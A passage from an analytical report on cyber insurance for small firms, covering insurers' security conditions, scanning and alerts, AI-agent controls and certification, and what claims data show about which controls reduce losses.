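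A firm could meet these conditions on paper and still be vulnerable. Mott and colleagues describe a company that truthfully reported having endpoint detection on all its machines, but the software was still in learning mode and had never blocked anything. Another insured firm had a backup procedure but had not made a backup for eighteen months. Requiring the firm to restore a file from its backup once a year would have revealed the missing backups.

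Brokers said that insurers were turning away whole sectors, such as local government and education, even when an applicant's security was excellent. The conditions of cover therefore gave these applicants no incentive to add controls such as MFA.

### Whether small firms added the controls

Mott and colleagues conclude that insurers' leverage "necessarily has forced" customers to adopt the controls. Their interviewees were well placed to see this happen. An underwriter interviewed for the same project described applicants who put the controls in place and came back two or three months later to buy a policy. Some insurers sold the policy at once but gave the customer 30 or 60 days to add MFA. These accounts show firms making changes in order to get cover, which a comparison of insured and uninsured firms does not.

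The interviews are weak evidence about small firms. Only seven of the 65 interviewees worked for organisations that buy insurance, and those organisations were in defence, finance, transport, technology and local government. Most of the others sold insurance, advised on security or worked for the state. Insurers have a reason to tell a government-funded researcher that their industry improves security. Nobody counted how many small customers had added a control, or checked whether they kept it.

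Several British participants also said that the tougher terms had not reached the smallest off-the-shelf policies. A security specialist explained why with the example of a business with £500,000 in yearly sales and a £1,500 policy. If its computer is ruined, the insurer can send a new laptop, which costs less than examining the business's security. This makes sense for ransomware at a firm with one computer, but much less for an AI agent, because a ten-person firm's agent may have access to clients' bank accounts holding far more than the firm earns in a year.

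Survey data suggest that insurers were not the main reason for the recent spread of multi-factor authentication (MFA) among very small firms in Britain. In the latest yearly survey by DSIT and the Home Office, the share of micro businesses that required two-factor authentication rose by eight percentage points, and 8% of micro businesses had a stand-alone cyber policy. If only stand-alone policies required MFA, insurers could have caused the whole rise only if nearly every micro business with such a policy had adopted MFA that year. Some wider business policies may also require it, and a broker's advice can influence firms that never buy cover. Even so, software vendors' default settings are a more likely explanation.

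### What happened when prices fell

Prices later fell as insurers competed for customers again. *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that American prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. No good public evidence shows whether insurers relaxed their conditions at the same time.

The loss ratio's rise from 48.7% to 53.0% could come from lower prices alone, with no change in policyholders' security. If claims stayed the same, a price cut of about 8% would be enough to produce it. An analyst at AM Best told Reinsurance News that insurers had raised prices immediately after the ransomware surge, but this time were cutting them faster even as losses grew. This resembles the earlier race to the bottom, but the rising loss ratio isn't enough to confirm it.

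Insurers have probably kept the MFA condition for ordinary stand-alone policies, because it now loses them few customers. Nearly all of the organisations that fill in the broker Marsh's self-assessment say they have MFA. A soft market is a bigger obstacle to new conditions that most applicants don't yet meet and would have to spend time on, which would include any condition about AI agents. Cyber insurers imposed the MFA condition only after heavy losses had frightened all of them at once, and nothing similar has happened with agents so far.

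The smallest policies leave insurers almost no money to enforce conditions. In 2024, cyber endorsements to other policies made up 55% of American cyber policies but brought in only 4% of the premiums. Business Insurance's figures imply an average premium of $120 to $150 a year for each endorsement, depending on whether the total includes foreign insurers. If half of that goes on claims, $60 to $75 remains for commission, overheads and any checking. The insurer could write a condition into the policy, but it could hardly afford to check before a loss whether the customer had met it.

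Insurers would find it easier to keep requiring controls if their competitors required the same minimum. MacColl and colleagues propose that British insurers agree on a minimum, based on the Cyber Essentials certificate, for firms with 11 to 250 employees. The ten-person bookkeeping firm would be one employee too small for it to apply. Reinsurers might establish a shared minimum without an agreement among insurers. By January 2021, insurers were passing on 46% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, according to Woods and Wolff. A reinsurer that covers several competing insurers could ask all of them to require the same minimum, so that none of them could win customers by dropping it.

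### Would the cyber conditions help with AI agents?

Erin Kenneally, who runs a company called DLTASKOP, says insurers' existing cyber conditions would have done nothing in 92% of AI incidents, though applying them to firms that use agents could save insurers trouble. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, writes that Kenneally collected 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026, using sources such as the AI Incident Database. For each, she judged whether a standard cyber control, in place beforehand, could plausibly have stopped the harm or made it much smaller. She found no such control for 329 of them. In the other 28, a control would have helped but not prevented the incident entirely.

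Her explanation is convincing. MFA confirms who is logging in, and endpoint detection looks for malicious activity. Neither can show that, in her words, "an authorized AI-generated decision is accurate, appropriate or within authority". When the bookkeeper's agent misreads a tax rule, nobody has broken in, so the security software has nothing to detect.

The 92% figure is much less useful to an underwriter of small firms because it covers AI incidents of every kind, including invented legal citations, discrimination and harmful chatbot answers, which no one expected MFA to prevent. Incidents where an agent had access to a firm's money or records would be a better sample, but Hinton gives no separate figure for them. Press reports are also a poor guide to what goes wrong at small firms, since mistakes such as paying a supplier twice don't make the news. Kenneally did the coding herself, and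 she gains if underwriters decide that their present methods don't work, because DLTASKOP aims to sell them evidence about AI risk.

The result also depends on which controls count as standard. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, the obvious remedy was a tested backup, which cyber insurers already require. Endpoint detection might have caught some of the malicious add-ons that people installed for OpenClaw. Restricting what each user can reach is one of the five parts of Cyber Essentials, and an insurer could apply the same rule to an agent. But none of the usual cyber conditions would have stopped the losses in Cowbell's three examples. So an insurer should keep the backup and access conditions for firms with agents, and add others for mistakes an agent makes with its own valid login.

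### A minimum list for the bookkeeping firm

A short list could contain narrow permissions, human approval of risky payments, spending caps, logs, a way to stop the agent, and the tested backup carried over from cyber insurance. The table applies the list to the hypothetical bookkeeping firm. The hours are rough estimates for an office manager with no technical training whose agent software offers the necessary settings.

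| Control | What the firm would have to do | Hours to set up | Hours a year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Stop the agent from deleting ledger entries, adding payees or sending email unapproved, and review its access every quarter | 2 | 2 |
| Human approval | Have a second person confirm any payment to a new or changed account, using a phone number already on file | 1 | 20 |
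| Spending caps | Limit the agent's monthly usage fees in its software, and its total daily payments at the bank | 0.5 | 1 |
| Logs | Switch them on, keep them for a year where the agent can't alter them, and read a sample each month | 1 | 2 |
| A way to stop the agent | Write down who disconnects it from the bank and email, and practise twice a year | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tested backup | Copy the ledger somewhere the agent can't reach, and restore it twice a year | 1 | 2 |
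| **Total** | | **7** | **28** |

At $35 an hour, the firm would spend $245 once and then $980 a year. The payment check accounts for $700 of the yearly cost. An insurer that worried about losing customers could start with the other five controls, which together take eight hours a year, or $280. They would do little against a fraudster's invoice, though, apart from capping how much the agent could send in a day.

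The approval condition needs careful wording. Staff at this firm already approve all 600 payments a month, but reading each one for a minute would take 120 hours a year, so many probably get only a glance. If the insurer required only "human approval", the firm could truthfully say it complied without changing anything. Checking payments to new and changed accounts would take a sixth of that time and focus staff on the payments a fraudster needs approved. It would not catch a duplicate payment to a regular supplier.

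To meet this condition, the bank or the software would have to block the payment, since the agent might ignore a plain-English instruction. A test payment would show whether the block works. Practising the shutdown can also reveal problems. For example, the agent may carry on paying bills if the office manager closes its window but leaves its access key active.

Some willing firms won't be able to comply. If the vendor offers no spending cap or keeps no usable log, the bookkeeper has to change vendors or go without cover. An insurer could reduce this problem by publishing a list of products that have the settings it requires. It might also give the firm 60 days after the policy starts to comply, as cyber insurers did with MFA, though the insurer would be covering an agent without the required controls in the meantime.

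### What AIUC-1 certifies

The firm's own settings can't make the model more reliable or better at ignoring instructions hidden in an invoice, so an insurer might ask for a certificate on these points. The best-known candidate is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An independent auditor reviews the safeguards and policies of the company seeking certification. Testers also attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data, invent facts or misuse the tools it controls. They repeat the tests at least every three months, which helps catch problems after a change of model.

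The certificate is mainly for companies that build or sell agents, so the bookkeeping firm would not normally seek one. But the firm could choose a certified agent, and its insurer could charge less if it did or require it to. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk and "possibly as a minimum requirement for insurability". They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. The comparison suits small deployers well because Underwriters Laboratories tests products such as lamps, so a shopkeeper can buy a safe lamp without understanding the wiring.

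An agent's risk depends heavily on what its owner connects it to, whereas a lamp does much the same thing in every shop. A certified bookkeeping agent with unlimited access to the firm's bank account can still send $40,000 to the wrong recipient. Because the certificate addresses only what the vendor controls, an insurer would also need something like the list above for the firm's own controls.

It is also too early to treat AIUC-1 certification as proof of lower risk, because no public claims record shows that certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses. The company that wrote the standard also sells insurance and would profit if other insurers made certification a condition of cover. Small vendors may struggle to pay for audits and repeated testing, so requiring certification could push bookkeepers towards a few large suppliers and increase accumulation risk. For now, an insurer could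 accept the certificate as one form of evidence and let uncertified vendors submit independent test results instead.

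## Scanning and monitoring after the policy is sold

The bookkeeping firm may meet every condition on the day it buys its policy and break one a month later, when the office manager gives the agent a new permission. Insurers used to learn of such changes late, if at all. Underwriters interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) worried that customers had to report only changes above a certain threshold, so an insurer might hear nothing before renewal. One thought a customer that had made no improvements in 12 months should pay more, because the threats had changed.

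Some cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems over the internet during the policy year, warn them about weaknesses and offer help. Most of the public evidence on the results comes from two American insurers, Coalition and At-Bay, which use that evidence to sell policies.

### How an outside scan works

Coalition describes its own process in some detail. At the bookkeeping firm it would go roughly as follows:

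1. Coalition starts with the web domains the firm listed when it applied. Coalition's *Are my insurance terms affected by these scan findings* explains that it then searches public records for related addresses, including security certificates and the registries that record who holds which internet address. The match is sometimes wrong, so the firm may get a warning about somebody else's server.
2. Every month it checks what is running at those addresses. Coalition says most of its scans use data that others have already collected. Sometimes it contacts a system directly to see what answers, without trying to break in. The answer can reveal a remote-access page that anyone can reach, or software with a known flaw.
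3. If Coalition finds a critical weakness, it alerts both the firm and its broker and explains how to fix it.
4. The broker can chase the firm. According to Coalition's *Accessing mid-term security alerts in the Broker Platform*, brokers can see which findings are open and when the client last logged in to read them.
5. The finding doesn't change the firm's cover during the policy year. If the weakness is still there at renewal, Coalition may refuse to renew until the firm has fixed it.

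Some insurers are harsher and exclude losses from known flaws the customer hadn't fixed. Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* criticises these policies. The exclusion gives a firm a strong reason to act on a warning, but an owner who doesn't understand the warning may lose her cover.

For many small customers, the scan also replaces the renewal form. Coalition renews some accounts automatically if they are below a revenue threshold, have made no claims and look secure in the scan, among other conditions. Others answer three questions about revenue, new domains and changes to the business, such as a merger or a new line of work. A firm that started using an AI agent during the policy year could therefore renew without anyone asking about it, unless Coalition adds a question to go with its new AI endorsements.

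### What a scan misses

The bookkeeping firm rents its email, ledger and tax software, so most of its data sits on other companies' computers. A scan of the firm's own internet addresses might find a website, some email settings and an office router. These are worth checking, but the scan can't show whether the backup works, whether a former employee can still log in, or whether anyone phones a supplier before sending money to a new account.

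Scans miss the causes of some costly claims. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) puts the average theft of funds from its customers at $285,000, and a fraudster can steal money with a convincing invoice, without exploiting any flaw that a scan could find. Another 14% of At-Bay's claims came through its customers' vendors and clients. These claims cost $145,000 on average, although nothing had failed in the insured firms' systems.

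### Whether firms act on alerts

Urgent alerts reach very small firms. Coalition's *Boundary Devices and Plugins Prompt Timely Remediation* covers 34 alerts sent between November 2025 and February 2026 about flaws that criminals were exploiting or seemed about to exploit. About half of the customers alerted had 25 or fewer employees. Coalition sends these alerts sparingly so that customers will read them. It sent none to 97% of customers and only one to most of the rest. For flaws that the US government later added to its own warning list, the alerts came an average of 6.7 days before the government's listing. Coalition doesn't say how many recipients fixed the problem.

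Some businesses don't act on the alerts they receive. PropertyCasualty360's *Security Alerts* (2024) describes a business to which Coalition sent 12 alerts in eight months about an exposed remote-access page. The business did not respond and was then hit by ransomware. The ransom was $500,000 even after negotiation. The firm's own security software had also been reporting suspicious activity for over a year.

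At-Bay's *How Active Risk Monitoring Lowers Losses by Keeping Your Business Secure* is more encouraging. It uses scans from April 2021 to July 2023 and reports that 80% of customers took less than two and a half months, on average, to fix the flaws At-Bay identified. At-Bay calls this twice as fast as the general population, but doesn't show that the two groups were alike in size or had the same kinds of flaw. This pace may also be too slow, since almost twice as many claims arrived in the first 30 days after a flaw appeared as afterward.

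The best evidence that warnings themselves cause fixes comes from outside insurance. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment on Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The researchers randomly split the operators of vulnerable systems into two groups and warned one first. In that group 39.5% fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for a warning. Because the split was random, the difference can't be due to more careful operators signing up for the early warning. But most of the warned operators had still not fixed the flaw by then, and people who run networks for a living should find such a message easier to act on than a bookkeeper would.

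### Whether alerts reduce claims

At-Bay reports that an organisation was 25% less likely to have any kind of cyber incident after resolving an alert, but it doesn't describe the comparison group. If it compared firms that resolved alerts with firms that left them open, the whole difference could be because careful firms are more likely to resolve alerts and less likely to have incidents anyway. Suppose 100 firms receive an alert about a flaw that no criminal uses. Fifty have careful owners and a 3% yearly chance of an incident, and the other fifty have a 4% chance. If only the careful owners fix the flaw, the firms that responded will be 25% less likely to have an incident, even though the alert prevented nothing.

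At-Bay's own explanation makes this more likely, because the company says that closing a flaw also lowers the risk of unrelated incidents. Updating a router doesn't stop an employee from paying a fake invoice, but an owner who updates the router promptly may well check invoices too.

At-Bay also concludes that small businesses benefit most, because among customers with an open alert, those with revenue under $50 million were 77% more likely to have a loss than larger ones. That figure compares small firms with large ones, but showing who benefits from alerts would require comparing small firms that resolved them with similar small firms that didn't. At-Bay's estimate that monitoring saves about $1,600 in expected losses per policy is also hard to apply to the bookkeeper. An insurer expects only $1,800 in claims on her $3,000 policy, so much of the average saving probably comes from bigger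 policies.

Comparisons between whole insurers have the same weakness. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) says its customers make 73% fewer claims than the industry average, and credits its choice of customers as well as its alerts. Trout and colleagues argue that monitoring pays because the quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios were, on average, 29% below the market. But that group was picked for its low loss ratios, so it would be below the market whether or not monitoring worked. Trout and colleagues respond that price differences can't explain so wide a spread. That is plausible, but careful selection of customers could explain much of it without making any firm safer.

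Monitoring also hasn't stopped claims from rising. At-Bay's claim frequency rose 7% in 2025 to its highest level since 2021. Coalition's rose 3%, to 1.54 claims per hundred policies, while its average loss fell 19% to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Claims might have risen faster without the alerts. Still, one criminal group, Akira, caused more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims that year. At-Bay says Akira almost entirely targeted companies using SonicWall network devices, which face the internet, where scans are most likely to find them.

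An insurer could settle much of this while still warning every affected customer. It could email every customer with a critical flaw, also telephone a random half of them, and compare the two groups' fixes and claims. If 3% of a thousand customers needed a half-hour call at $60 an hour, the calls would cost only $900, or 90 cents per policy.

### Whether outside data predict incidents

Scans may help an insurer set prices even if its alerts to customers change nothing. SiliconANGLE's *Report finds just one unpatched vulnerability increases the risk* (2023) reported Coalition's finding that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those using software its maker no longer supported were three times as likely to have an incident. Coalition's slides for a meeting of state regulators, published by the NAIC (2024), list similar comparisons that At-Bay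 and Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, made between scan results and claims. All three companies have claims data that outsiders lack, but they also gain if scans turn out to predict losses.

Academic researchers mostly have to work with incidents that became public. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, combined several public databases of incidents with 527 facts about each organisation, such as its opening hours, licences and customer reviews. Their models identified which kinds of incident an organisation had more accurately with these facts than with industry and revenue alone, but were still poor at estimating how many incidents it would have. The facts came from a commercial data company and did not include network scans, so the study is stronger evidence for using outside data in general than for Coalition's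 method.

A factor that predicts incidents may not help a firm prevent them. If bookkeepers with bad reviews have more incidents, an insurer can charge them more, but better reviews won't protect their clients' money. Finding an open remote-access page is more useful because the firm can close it.

### Advice, training and other services

Many policies come with services that a small firm would otherwise have to buy. Pain and Romanosky's report for the Geneva Association (2026) lists staff training, round-the-clock helplines and security software among them. At-Bay gives its cyber customers free access to advisers. Helvetia, a Swiss insurer, introduces small customers to a company that spends two days trying to break into their systems from outside. The customer pays a fixed fee for the test.

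In the same report, two Coalition employees, Sezaneh Seymour and Daniel Woods, admit that an alert is useless to a customer that can't act on it. Coalition therefore runs a support centre that guides customers through repairs. For a firm with no IT staff, this help may well be worth more than the scan. There are no good figures on how many small firms use such services. Coalition lets brokers resend invitations to its alert system, which suggests that getting customers to log in at all takes some work.

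Insurers may reward customers who take part by lowering their deductible. If the bookkeeper's deductible falls from $10,000 to $5,000 and she has a 2% chance of a loss each year, the change is worth $100 a year to her, which may be enough to make her log in. But it also gives her less reason to check payments, because checking them now saves her $50 a year on her deductible instead of $100.

Shauhin Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) is much more sceptical. Talesh, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, interviewed people in the industry, observed it at work and analysed its documents. He argues that American privacy law is so fragmented, and government oversight so weak, that insurers have become regulators in practice. He considers this regulation mostly symbolic, because insurers' services make them and their customers look responsible without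 much improving customers' security. He also says that insurers and security companies have spread the belief that every customer needs certain technical tools, and that government agencies and rating agencies then defer to what insurers do without evidence that it works.

Talesh's fieldwork is well suited to showing how a service comes to look like security and why nobody in the chain has much reason to check whether it works. It can't show how many break-ins the services prevented, so "largely symbolic" is too strong for an alert that leads a firm to close an exposed page, though the phrase fits a training video that nobody watches. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) reaches a milder version of the same conclusion, that most policies do more to help firms deal with a breach than to prevent one.

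Insurers could easily repeat this with AI agents. An insurer could send every customer a course on responsible AI and report that 80% had completed it, even though the customers' agents still had permission to send payments to anyone.

### What an agent's own records could show

An outside scan will reveal almost nothing about the bookkeeping firm's agent because the agent runs on the vendor's computers. More broadly, according to CSIS, insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed controls exist.

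Telemetry could fill part of this gap. Trout and colleagues list the records a model provider or cloud company might share with an insurer and compare them with the driving data that some vehicle insurers collect. The table uses invented examples to show how some of their suggestions would apply to the bookkeeping firm.

| Record | What it might reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, meaning each use of the email, ledger or bank connection | The agent has started adding new payees | Whether someone at the firm asked it to |
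| Approvals | Staff approved 600 payments, most of them within three seconds | Whether the slower approvers read the invoices |
| Blocked requests | The provider's filters stopped 40 requests this week and none last week | Whether this was an attack or a badly tuned filter |
| Model version | The vendor changed the model on 3 March | Whether the new model makes more mistakes |
| Usage limits | The agent reached its limit twice this month | Whether it was stuck in a loop or just busy |

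The record of approvals would be especially useful, because an insurer can't tell from a questionnaire or a screenshot of the settings whether staff are approving requests without reading them.

For small deployers, the software vendor is usually a better source of the records than the model provider. The provider's customer is the vendor, which may send it requests from thousands of bookkeepers through one account. Unless the vendor labels each request, the provider can't tell an insurer what happened at a particular firm. The provider may also see that the agent asked to make a payment without knowing whether the bank sent it. To get records from vendors, an insurer would need an agreement with each popular one.

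Trout and colleagues expect insurers to begin with frequent audits and later move to shared telemetry, which they think would make it economical to cover many more small firms. Nobody has yet shown that such monitoring reduces losses from AI agents.

### Cowbell's connectors and Harbor

Cowbell's new policy for small firms may be an early version of this. Bacudo reports that businesses using Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT can access Cowbell's three AI risk factors through its "connectors". The connectors might read a firm's settings and activity to work out its scores, or they might only let the owner look up the scores from inside a chatbot. In the second case, Cowbell would learn nothing about how the agent behaves. Even a connector that reads activity in ChatGPT might miss a bookkeeping agent that the firm rents from another vendor.

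Harbor has a more ambitious product. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) relays the company's account. Harbor says it inventories a customer's agents and measures the risk of each. It checks every decision against the customer's own rules and blocks any decision that breaks them. It measures the risk again whenever an agent's model, tools or data change, and then insures the risk that remains.

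If the bookkeeper had used Harbor with a rule that a second person must confirm every new bank account, the agent's $40,000 payment to a fraudster should not have gone through. An alert after the payment would have been much less useful. Harbor would still allow a second payment of the same invoice to a regular supplier unless the firm had also written a rule about duplicates. Harbor's customers are banks, insurers and other regulated companies, which have people to write such rules, but a small firm would need a ready-made set.

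Harbor argues that a company that pays for losses has a strong incentive to measure risk properly and make the controls work. That is an advantage over a security company that gets paid whether or not its product works. But Harbor has less incentive to avoid blocking good payments, because the customer bears the loss if a supplier goes unpaid and stops delivering. A small firm would want an easy way to release a blocked payment, with a second person involved so that staff don't release payments without checking them.

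### What monitoring costs a small firm

The bookkeeping agent's records contain clients' names, salaries and tax details, which the firm has a duty to protect. An insurer seldom needs any of this. Settings, counts and times would be enough for most of the items in the table above, and the insurer could wait until there is a claim to ask for the invoices themselves.

The firm should also find out whether the insurer can use the records against it. Records of three-second approvals might prompt the insurer to call and offer help, or to refuse a later claim. If owners fear a refusal, they will keep the telemetry switched off, especially those with the most to hide. Coalition's rule that a weakness found during the year doesn't affect current cover would be a good model for agents.

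Firms can also become dependent on the monitoring. A firm whose insurer also checks its agents' payments loses those checks when it changes insurer, so it may accept a higher premium or worse terms to avoid switching. And if thousands of firms route their agents' payments through one monitor, a fault in it could halt all of those payments. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike had a fix within hours, but Delta Air Lines still cancelled 7,000 flights.

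Monitoring also takes up the office manager's time. Her agent makes 7,200 payments a year, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them gives her 72 false alarms a year. At a 2% yearly risk, she can expect one real fraud in 50 years, or 3,600 false alarms for each real one. She will have stopped reading the alerts long before the real one arrives. An insurer could avoid most of these false alarms by alerting her only when the agent gains a permission or someone switches off the approval step. Such changes should be rare, and she can reverse one in a few minutes without calling an IT specialist.

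## What claims data reveal about which controls work

When a customer makes a claim, an insurer can look up which controls that customer reported when it applied for coverage. By comparing thousands of customers, the insurer should be able to learn which controls prevent losses. It could then tell a ten-person firm which control to add first. Few others could give this advice, because few have data on both controls and losses.

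### Marsh McLennan's ranking

In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, published *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. The paper compared clients' answers to Marsh's long self-assessment form with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The clients were in the United States and Canada, according to Computer Weekly, but Marsh McLennan doesn't give their number or size.

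For each question, it calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = (share of firms answering no that had an event) ÷ (share of firms answering yes that had an event)

An event was either a paid claim or a notice to the insurer about something that caused no insured loss. A signal of 2 means that firms without the control had events twice as often as firms with it, and a signal of 1 means no difference.

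| Control | Signal strength | Clients that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce safe settings on the firm's systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security software | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sending staff test phishing emails every year | 1.76 | 89% |
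| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |
| MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 | not given |
| MFA for administrators | 0.85 | not given |
| MFA for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 | not given |
| All three kinds of MFA together | 1.44 | not given |

The figure for hardening depends on very few firms. About 9.6% of all clients had an event that year. If that rate applies to the firms that answered this question, about 8% of firms with hardening had an event, compared with 45% of those without. In a sample of 1,000 firms, about 40 would lack hardening, and 18 of those would have had an event. Six fewer events among them would lower the signal from 5.6 to about 3.7. A firm that lacks something 96% of its peers have is probably neglecting other things too.

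The two patching results suggest the same problem. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet fixing high-severity flaws within a week had the stronger signal. A likely reason is that only well-staffed IT departments fix less urgent flaws that quickly, and they also prevent incidents in many other ways. Marsh McLennan tested each control on its own, so it could not separate the effect of fast patching from the effects of that other work.

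MFA did surprisingly badly, given that insurers had just made it a condition of cover. Firms that required it for administrators had slightly more events than firms that didn't. Marsh McLennan says MFA works only when a firm uses it everywhere, since an attacker needs only one unprotected login. That explanation is plausible, but the signal for all three kinds together is still weak, at 1.44.

These results are a poor guide for a ten-person firm. Coalition, which insures many small businesses, had about 1.5 claims per hundred policies in 2025. Marsh's clients had events six times as often, partly because Marsh McLennan also counted notices, but probably also because the clients were larger. The hypothetical bookkeeping firm is unlikely to own tools that push settings to every machine, so its owner couldn't simply switch on the top-ranked control.

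### Later studies

Marsh has since repeated the exercise with thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), hardening again ranked first, followed by endpoint detection, logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident planning. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response were 13% less likely to have a material incident. A rehearsal can limit the damage from a break-in but can hardly prevent one. Marsh thinks rehearsals lead firms to invest in other controls. Well-run firms may also be more likely to hold rehearsals.

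Nearly all of these organisations had MFA by 2025 (Risk & Insurance, *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, 2025), so Marsh compared types of MFA instead. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other MFA.

The broadest review of such evidence is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* by Woods and Seymour (2024). Both work at Coalition, and Woods also works at the University of Edinburgh. They collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that linked controls to real incidents. The studies measured things too differently to average, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked high. The top control was reducing the number of ways into a firm's systems, which includes hardening the systems and closing unneeded connections. Installing security updates quickly came second.

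Woods and Seymour found this reassuring, because nobody makes much money from telling firms to install free updates. But exposed systems and missing updates are also what Coalition scans for. Woods and Seymour acknowledge the related problem that researchers study what is easy to measure, and few of the 18 studies looked at controls inside a firm.

The review makes the weak result for MFA even more surprising. Microsoft found that MFA cut the risk of losing control of an account by 99%, and Google found that MFA tied to a device stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks. Both companies were studying their own products, but bias alone can't explain such a large gap from Marsh McLennan's figures. The results differ partly because these studies counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted firms. If the bookkeeping firm protects 19 of its 20 accounts, each of the 19 is much safer, but a thief can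 still use the twentieth. Marsh McLennan's larger clients may also face more determined attackers.

Another of the 18 studies shows how easily a control can get credit for an effect it didn't cause. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. MFA can't restore locked files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with MFA were better run, and so better able to recover.

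Some of the insurers' findings are more useful to a small firm because they concern a choice it makes, such as which email system to use. At-Bay reported a claim rate of 0.19% among customers that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers, 0.14% among those that rented Microsoft's online version and 0.07% among those that used Google's. These rates are so low that they presumably cover only some kinds of claim. Firms that use Google's email may also be younger or smaller, so switching provider might not halve a firm's risk. Still, an owner can act on this finding without an IT department, and only an insurer or someone with similar records could have produced it.

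### Why precautions can look harmful

Firms often add controls because they have just had an incident. A later survey will show both the incident and the controls, and a careless reader may conclude that the controls did not help.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 bookkeepers check payments to new accounts at the start of the year. The check halves the yearly risk of a loss from 2% to 1%. Over the year, 20 of the firms with the check have a loss, as do 160 of the 8,000 without it. Half of those 160 then add the check. A researcher who surveys everyone in December finds this:

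| In December | Firms | Had a loss that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the check | 2,080 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Don't have it | 7,920 | 80 | 1.0% |

A control that halves the risk now seems to increase it almost fivefold, because the incident led to the control. Economists call this reverse causation. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistics of this kind give spurious results about security.

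In *A New Approach to Quantifying, Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk*, one of the few studies of smaller businesses, Gandal, Riordan and Bublil (2020) examined 990 British firms with more than 15 employees and less than £250 million in revenue. They found that 43% of firms with a visible weakness had suffered an incident, against 18% of firms with none. When they added precautions to their statistical model, firms with more precautions had more incidents. They attributed this to firms installing precautions after an incident, which may be right, but they couldn't check because they had only one snapshot of each firm. One of their four precautions was having a login page on the website, which also gives attackers something to attack. The data came from Kovrr, a company that models cyber risk for insurers and employs Bublil.

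*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that attacks lead to controls. The study matched each of 102 American organisations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had reported no attack. In 2018, the future victims had security products in an average of 1.9 out of 12 categories, and the others in 2.0. By 2022, the averages were 4.3 for the victims and 3.6 for the others. Someone who looked only at 2022 would have found that the victims had more security. These were not small firms, and a small firm may have less money left for new products after an attack.

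Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to get around the problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using a government survey of Israeli firms with more than ten employees. They analyzed the 993 firms that knew about a 2017 government security guide. In a plain comparison, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. They then compared firms that said they had fully followed the guide with firms that had not, reasoning that the first group had mostly added their precautions before the incidents.

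After adjusting for size, industry and similar features, the firms that followed the guide had about 1.2 more precautions and an incident rate about six percentage points lower. Dividing the second difference by the first gives a fall of 4.7 points for each extra precaution. If precautions had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 9% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

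The method assumes that following the guide reduced incidents only through the precautions on the survey's list. But a firm that works through a 140-page government document probably also has staff who are careful about what they click on, and their care may account for some of the reduction. Gandal and colleagues also note that some firms may have followed the guide because of an earlier incident, which would make the precautions look less useful than they are.

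Woods and Seymour quote this study's estimate that the chance of an incident falls from 80% to 42% for firms with six basic precautions, including MFA and prompt updates. That estimate is for large firms with high revenue that sell online and use cloud services. The model subtracts the same 38 points from every firm's risk, so the estimate can't apply to small firms. For a firm with none of the model's risky features, the published figures imply a 26% chance of an incident without the six precautions and minus 12% with them. The study also counted failed attacks that staff had to deal with as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident reported any harm.

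Insurers should be able to get better evidence than these surveys provide, since the application form records a customer's controls before the policy year begins. Marsh McLennan doesn't say whether its clients answered before or after their claims. If some had added MFA after a ransomware attack to renew their insurance, that alone could have made MFA look ineffective.

### How many firms it takes

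Even with perfect timing, an insurer needs a lot of customers to see a difference in rare events. Suppose it wants to know whether a control lowers the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1.4%. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and asks for an 80% chance, called power, of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of firms needed in each group is

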